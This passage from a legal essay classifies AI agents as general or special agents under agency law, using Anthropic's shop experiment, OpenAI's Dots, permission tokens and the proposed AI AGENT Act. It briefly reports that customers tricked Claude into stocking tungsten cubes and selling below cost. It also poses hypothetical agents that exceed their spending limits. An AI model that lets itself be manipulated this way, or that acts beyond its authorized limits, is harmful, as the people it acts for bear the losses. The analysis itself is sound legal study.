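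Section 161 would probably separate the two cases in the same way, assuming each chatbot was a general agent. An agent that answers questions about fares usually explains the refund rules too, but customer service does not usually include discounting most of the price.

### Claude's shop

In 2025 Anthropic let its AI model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. It ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shop's refrigerator. The results were poor. As Desai and Riedl recount, Claude was tricked into stocking tungsten cubes and sold some goods below cost. It also refused an offer that would have given it a markup of 567%.

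Anthropic began a second phase later that year with newer models. It added another AI agent as chief executive and opened shops in New York and London. The business did better, though the agents still made mistakes that a human manager would probably have avoided.

Of these four cases, Claude's job in the first phase is the clearest example of a general agent's assignment. Like the grocery manager, it had a standing position and did not need new permission for each purchase or sale. Its losses don't affect its class, which depends on the job it was given and not on how well it did that job. The length of the experiment doesn't matter much either, because a manager who leaves after a month still held a continuing job during that month.

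The tungsten cubes show that classing an AI agent as general might do little to settle whether its principal is bound by an order. Suppose Anthropic had privately told Claude not to buy chocolate or metal, and Claude had ordered both from suppliers who knew it was managing a snack shop. The chocolate supplier would have a good argument under § 161, because snack shops usually buy chocolate. The metal supplier would not, even though the same general agent had placed both orders. This dispute could not have arisen in the experiment itself, because Andon Labs played the wholesaler and knew how Anthropic had set up the shop.

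### A personal agent with standing access

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They can act without waiting for a request each time. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

Access is not the same as authority, even though standing access makes a Dot look like a general agent. Chopra and White describe an AI agent's authority as the range of contracts it has both permission and the means to make. Connecting a bank card gives the Dot the means, but permission has to come from what the user has asked for or agreed to. Blycha and colleagues similarly distinguish technical authorization from the legal authority under which an AI agent acts.

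If a user connects an email account and a card so that a Dot can replace a broken kettle, the Dot has a special agent's assignment. That assignment ends when the kettle arrives, even though the Dot may still have access to both accounts. The Dot is given a general agent's assignment if the user tells it to keep the house supplied and answer routine email. This second use seems closer to what Dots are for, so "general" probably describes a typical Dot better.

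A Dot could also have both kinds of assignment at once. A housekeeper who does the weekly shopping is a general agent for that work, and if her employer asks her to sell the family car, she is a special agent for the sale. A Dot that buys the groceries every week might also be asked, just once, to find and book a wedding venue. Calling the software itself general or special would hide the difference between the two assignments.

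Even an accurate label might have little effect on a Dot's purchases. A store that receives an order through the user's own account will usually think it is dealing with the user, so § 161 would not apply. *Agents Aren't Agents* sees no agency relationship in a similar case, where a coding tool updates a blog under its user's name. The tool approach is simpler because it treats the order as the user's own.

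## Using the distinction to set an AI agent's permissions

Treating a Dot's order as the user's own settles who pays, but the user still has to decide how much to let the software do. The distinction between general and special agents is more useful for that decision, because setting up an AI agent is much like choosing whether to hire a person for a single job or for a position.

When making that choice, it is easy to confuse what the user has authorized, what the software can technically do, and what a third party can see. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to spend no more than $300 and connects a credit card with a $5,000 limit. The agent has authority to spend $300 but is able to spend $5,000, and a store sees only that the card works. The agent could overspend by thousands of dollars by mistake, and the user and the store could end up in a dispute because the store never saw the $300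 limit.

### What the user has authorized

Users rarely spell out everything they want. Kolt's example is an instruction that the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman proposed as a test for AI: make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which platform the agent may use, what it may sell, which customers it may approach or how it may advertise. The agent has to use its discretion, as human agents always have. Under the Restatement (Third), human agents must make a reasonable inference about what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, go back and ask.

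Kolt notes that a principal who has to answer a lot of questions gains less from delegating. He also raises the possibility of training AI agents to be "humble", meaning uncertain about their users' goals, so that they are more likely to ask.

Desai and Riedl give a more everyday example. At 3 p.m., a boss tells an assistant that a document must urgently reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to choose the expensive service, because the boss stressed urgency and gave no instructions about cost. If the assistant had paid out of pocket, the boss would have to reimburse the $150.

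An AI agent's technical limits can be narrower than its authority as well as wider. If a developer had capped every payment at $100, for example, the agent could not have chosen FedEx, even if its user would gladly have paid.

### What the software can do

Desai and Riedl rely more on technical limits than on legal penalties. They emphasize the application programming interface (API), a fixed format for one program to send requests to another and get replies. A language model on its own only produces text. It can book a flight or charge a card through an API only if a developer connects it and the company at the other end accepts the request.

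In one example, Marla asks her AI agent to find the best phonograph under $500. The agent searches several stores, recommends one at $399 and waits for her approval before ordering. Marla can have her bank alert her to any payment over $250, and she can contest the charge afterward.

In another example, Marla forgets to set a maximum price for a rare book. Two sellers' pricing programs have kept raising their prices in response to each other, and the cheapest copy now costs $24 million. The agent tries to buy it, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit.

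The second example is only partly reassuring, because the card company stopped the purchase based on Marla's credit limit and didn't know what she was willing to pay for a book. With a $5,000 limit, it could have approved a $4,000 book. Desai and Riedl also suggest coding the user's own spending limit into the software, which would catch smaller mistakes.

Some AI agents don't need a store's API. Kolt describes OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which typed, clicked and scrolled in a browser much as a person would. A store can't use its API to restrict an agent that shops through the same web pages as human customers.

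### A single job or a position

A permission modeled on a special agent would cover one task, cap spending and end when the task is done. A permission modeled on a general agent would give standing access for a class of tasks, and someone would review it periodically. Two technical proposals include most of the components needed for both kinds of permission, although neither is organized around the legal labels.

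*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give, for example, a calendar program access to bookings on an airline's site. The user would sign a delegation token, a digital record that identifies the user and the AI agent. The token could state what the agent may do, and should include conditions such as an expiry time or a way to revoke it. It could go inside a verifiable credential, a signed statement that a store can check for forgery.

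Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents are fixed after it is issued. Their system would check an agent's permissions each time it acts. In their example, a user named Bob authorizes an AI agent for one hour. The agent can view a folder during that hour because Bob is allowed to view it and the agent is working in the part of the organization that the folder belongs to. The agent loses access when the hour ends, or earlier if someone removes it from that part of the organization.

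Ibrahim and Li describe six types of delegation, which a user can combine. The table applies them to an agent that buys one printer and an agent that keeps an office supplied. The settings are illustrative and don't come from Ibrahim and Li.

| Type of delegation | Buying one printer | Restocking an office |
|---|---|---|
| Full: everything the user may do | No | No |
| Scoped: only certain actions or resources | One printer, up to $300 | Office supplies, up to $2,000 a month |
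| Conditional: only in stated circumstances | Only until an order goes through | Only for delivery to the office |
| Temporal: only for a set time | One week at most | Three months, unless a manager renews it |
| Depth-bounded: limits on passing the job to other agents | May not pass it on | May use one other agent to compare prices |
| Group: several people must approve | Not needed | Two managers for any item over $1,000 |

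The condition in the printer column matters because an expiry date alone would not end the permission once the agent had bought a printer. An agent with a week-long token could buy one printer on Monday and another on Tuesday.

Under the printer permission, the user can lose at most $300, but the agent will interrupt more often. If the best printer costs $310, the agent must ask or settle for a worse one, and the user will have to grant a new permission when the toner runs out. Under the office permission, the agent might work for weeks without asking anything, but it could spend $6,000 on the wrong things before the next quarterly review.

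Asking for approval too often can also make a permission less safe. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users approve requests without properly reading them. They suggest combining fixed rules for common cases with questions about unusual ones. In the office, the agent might buy paper and toner freely, be blocked from buying anything on a forbidden list, and ask a manager before buying a coffee machine.

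### Who pays for the $450 printer

Suppose these limits exist only as written instructions, and both agents violate them. A user tells the first agent to buy one printer for at most $300, and it buys one for $450. The second agent restocks an office on a budget of $2,000 a month and has a private instruction not to buy printers, but it also buys one for $450.

Assume, contrary to current law, that both AI agents are legal agents. Each seller knows that the agent is buying for someone else. The first seller has never heard from the user. The second knows that the company has put its agent in charge of restocking, because the company has paid for the agent's orders for months.

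If the limits are hidden, the first seller bears the loss under the Restatement (Second). The agent is a special agent, so under § 161A its unauthorized purchase doesn't ordinarily bind the user, who owes nothing and can send the printer back. A user who knowingly keeps it ratifies the purchase and owes the full $450, not $300.

The first seller probably loses under the Restatement (Third) too, because its only evidence of the software's authority came from the software itself. The seller could argue that shopping agents customarily have authority to pay the market price, but AI shopping agents may be too new for a court to find such a custom.

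The company that owns the office has to pay under both Restatements. Its agent is general, so under § 161 the question is whether buying a printer usually goes with restocking an office. A printer is a less obvious case than sugar for a grocery, because it lasts for years. But someone who keeps an office supplied would normally replace a broken printer, and the seller had no reason to suspect that the purchase was forbidden. Under § 2.03 of the Restatement (Third), the seller can rely on the job the company gave the agent and on the months of paid orders.

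If the agents show their limits in a credential, both sellers bear the loss under either Restatement. The office's seller now has notice of the ban, so § 161 doesn't protect that seller, and it can't reasonably believe that the agent may buy printers. The first seller loses whatever argument it had about custom.

| | Limit hidden | Limit shown in a credential |
|---|---|---|
| One printer, Restatement (Second) | Seller | Seller |
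| One printer, Restatement (Third) | Probably seller | Seller |
| Office restocking, Restatement (Second) | Company | Seller |
| Office restocking, Restatement (Third) | Company | Seller |

Whether an agent is general or special therefore matters only while its limit is hidden. In either case, whoever bears the loss has less recourse than usual, because a human agent who exceeds their authority can become liable for the deal, as Desai and Riedl note, but an AI agent has no money to pay with. It would be better for the seller's software to read the credential and refuse the order, since nobody would then bear a loss.

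South and colleagues argue that verifiable permissions reduce the need to rely on apparent authority. This seems right if the credential is complete, but an incomplete one could leave the user worse off than no credential at all. Suppose the first user signs a credential stating that the agent may buy a printer, but leaves out the $300 cap. The seller can rely on the user's statement, so the user would probably owe $450 through apparent authority under either Restatement.

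A monthly budget is harder to show to a seller than a price cap. A seller who sees a limit of $2,000 a month can't tell whether the agent has already spent $1,900 elsewhere. The seller would have to check a running total with the company or its bank before accepting the order.

### The same purchases under electronic-transactions law

A court could instead apply the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 states have adopted, according to South and colleagues. Because UETA's comments take the tool approach, the court could hold both buyers to their orders without considering the agents' authority. The buyer who wanted one printer would then initially owe $450, the opposite of the result under § 161A.

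UETA also has rules about errors, but they may not help these buyers. Under one rule, if the parties agreed on a security procedure and one party misses an error because it didn't follow the procedure, the other may be able to avoid the consequences. A buyer could try this argument if the store had agreed to check credentials but didn't. But the store could reply that there was no error in the transaction, because it received exactly the order the software sent.

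Another rule can help someone who makes a mistake while dealing with an electronic agent that provides no reasonable way to correct it. For example, it could help a shopper who types 30 instead of 3 at an automated checkout. The printer cases differ because the buyers' own software made the mistake.

### Whether narrow permissions are enough

Small, single-job permissions limit the damage an AI agent can do, but they don't remove the need for judgment. An instruction to buy one printer for at most $300 leaves open whether the price includes tax and delivery, and whether a refurbished model will do. The agent might also choose a $120 printer that commits the user to $15 a month for ink. That purchase is under the cap on the first day, but after thirteen months it will have cost the user $315.

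More precise rules solve only part of this problem. South and colleagues think formal rules work well for limiting resources, such as the accounts an agent can open, but less well for open-ended tasks. Plain language is better for describing tasks, but they consider it too ambiguous to enforce permissions by itself. They propose that software translate a user's instructions into formal rules for the user to check, though they concede that users may miss translation mistakes.

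Small permissions can also add up to a standing role. Suppose the office manager approves each purchase separately, two hundred times in a year, instead of giving the agent a continuing job. Formally, these are special assignments, but if she approves them all without reading them, the agent is in practice running the office's supplies, and a court applying § 3 might find continuity of service. After two hundred paid orders, a supplier also has good reason to believe that the agent may place the next one.

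Access can also accumulate if old permissions stay active. In Ibrahim and Li's system, someone could look up which AI agents still have access to a person's health records. Even a user who has only approved single jobs needs to run this kind of check. For the office, a standing permission with a budget, a list of allowed goods and a real review every few months may be safer than two hundred approvals that nobody reads.

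### Scope and revocation in the AI AGENT Act

A permission is of little use, however carefully the user sets it, if websites refuse to deal with the agent. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether people can have software do what they may already do by hand in their own accounts. They define a delegation right as "revocable, identity-preserving, scope-limited, and mode-specific". The user can end the arrangement, and the agent acts as the user's representative, with no more power than the user has. The right concerns only how the user exercises existing privileges.

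Zhang and Xu use an economic model to compare ways of allocating this control. If platforms can refuse any AI agent, users and developers invest too little in using and improving agents, because a platform could later shut those agents out. If platforms must accept any agent a user chooses, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to other people. Zhang and Xu therefore favor protecting access for agents that meet certified standards, including revocability and explicit authorization. Their simulations show how this could work but don't estimate its effects in any real dispute.

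Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act of 2026 would similarly guarantee access, with conditions. Online platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to maintain an interface for "custodial user agents". Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* quotes the draft's definition of these as software that a user expressly authorizes to interact with a platform "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner".

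The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to identify open protocols for this, or develop standards if none exist. According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, these would cover credentials that limit an agent's scope, real-time revocation and auditable records of the agent's actions. A summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) adds that agents would have to act in the user's best interest and make clear to websites that they have valid authorization. The Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents.

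Accounts from July 2026 differ on how far the Act had progressed. DLA Piper called it a discussion draft on July 1, while another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), cited it as S. 5051, the form of number given to bills introduced in the Senate. Both firms described what it would do if it became law.

The Act's definition could cover both printer agents, since a standing permission to buy office supplies is still limited in scope and the definition doesn't require a spending cap or an expiry date. The kind of credentials the Act describes could show a seller the $300 limit or the ban on printers, but many sellers would be too small to fall under the access rule. Davis Wright Tremaine also lists liability for an agent that exceeds its authorization as an open question, so the Act might not settle who pays for the $450 printer.
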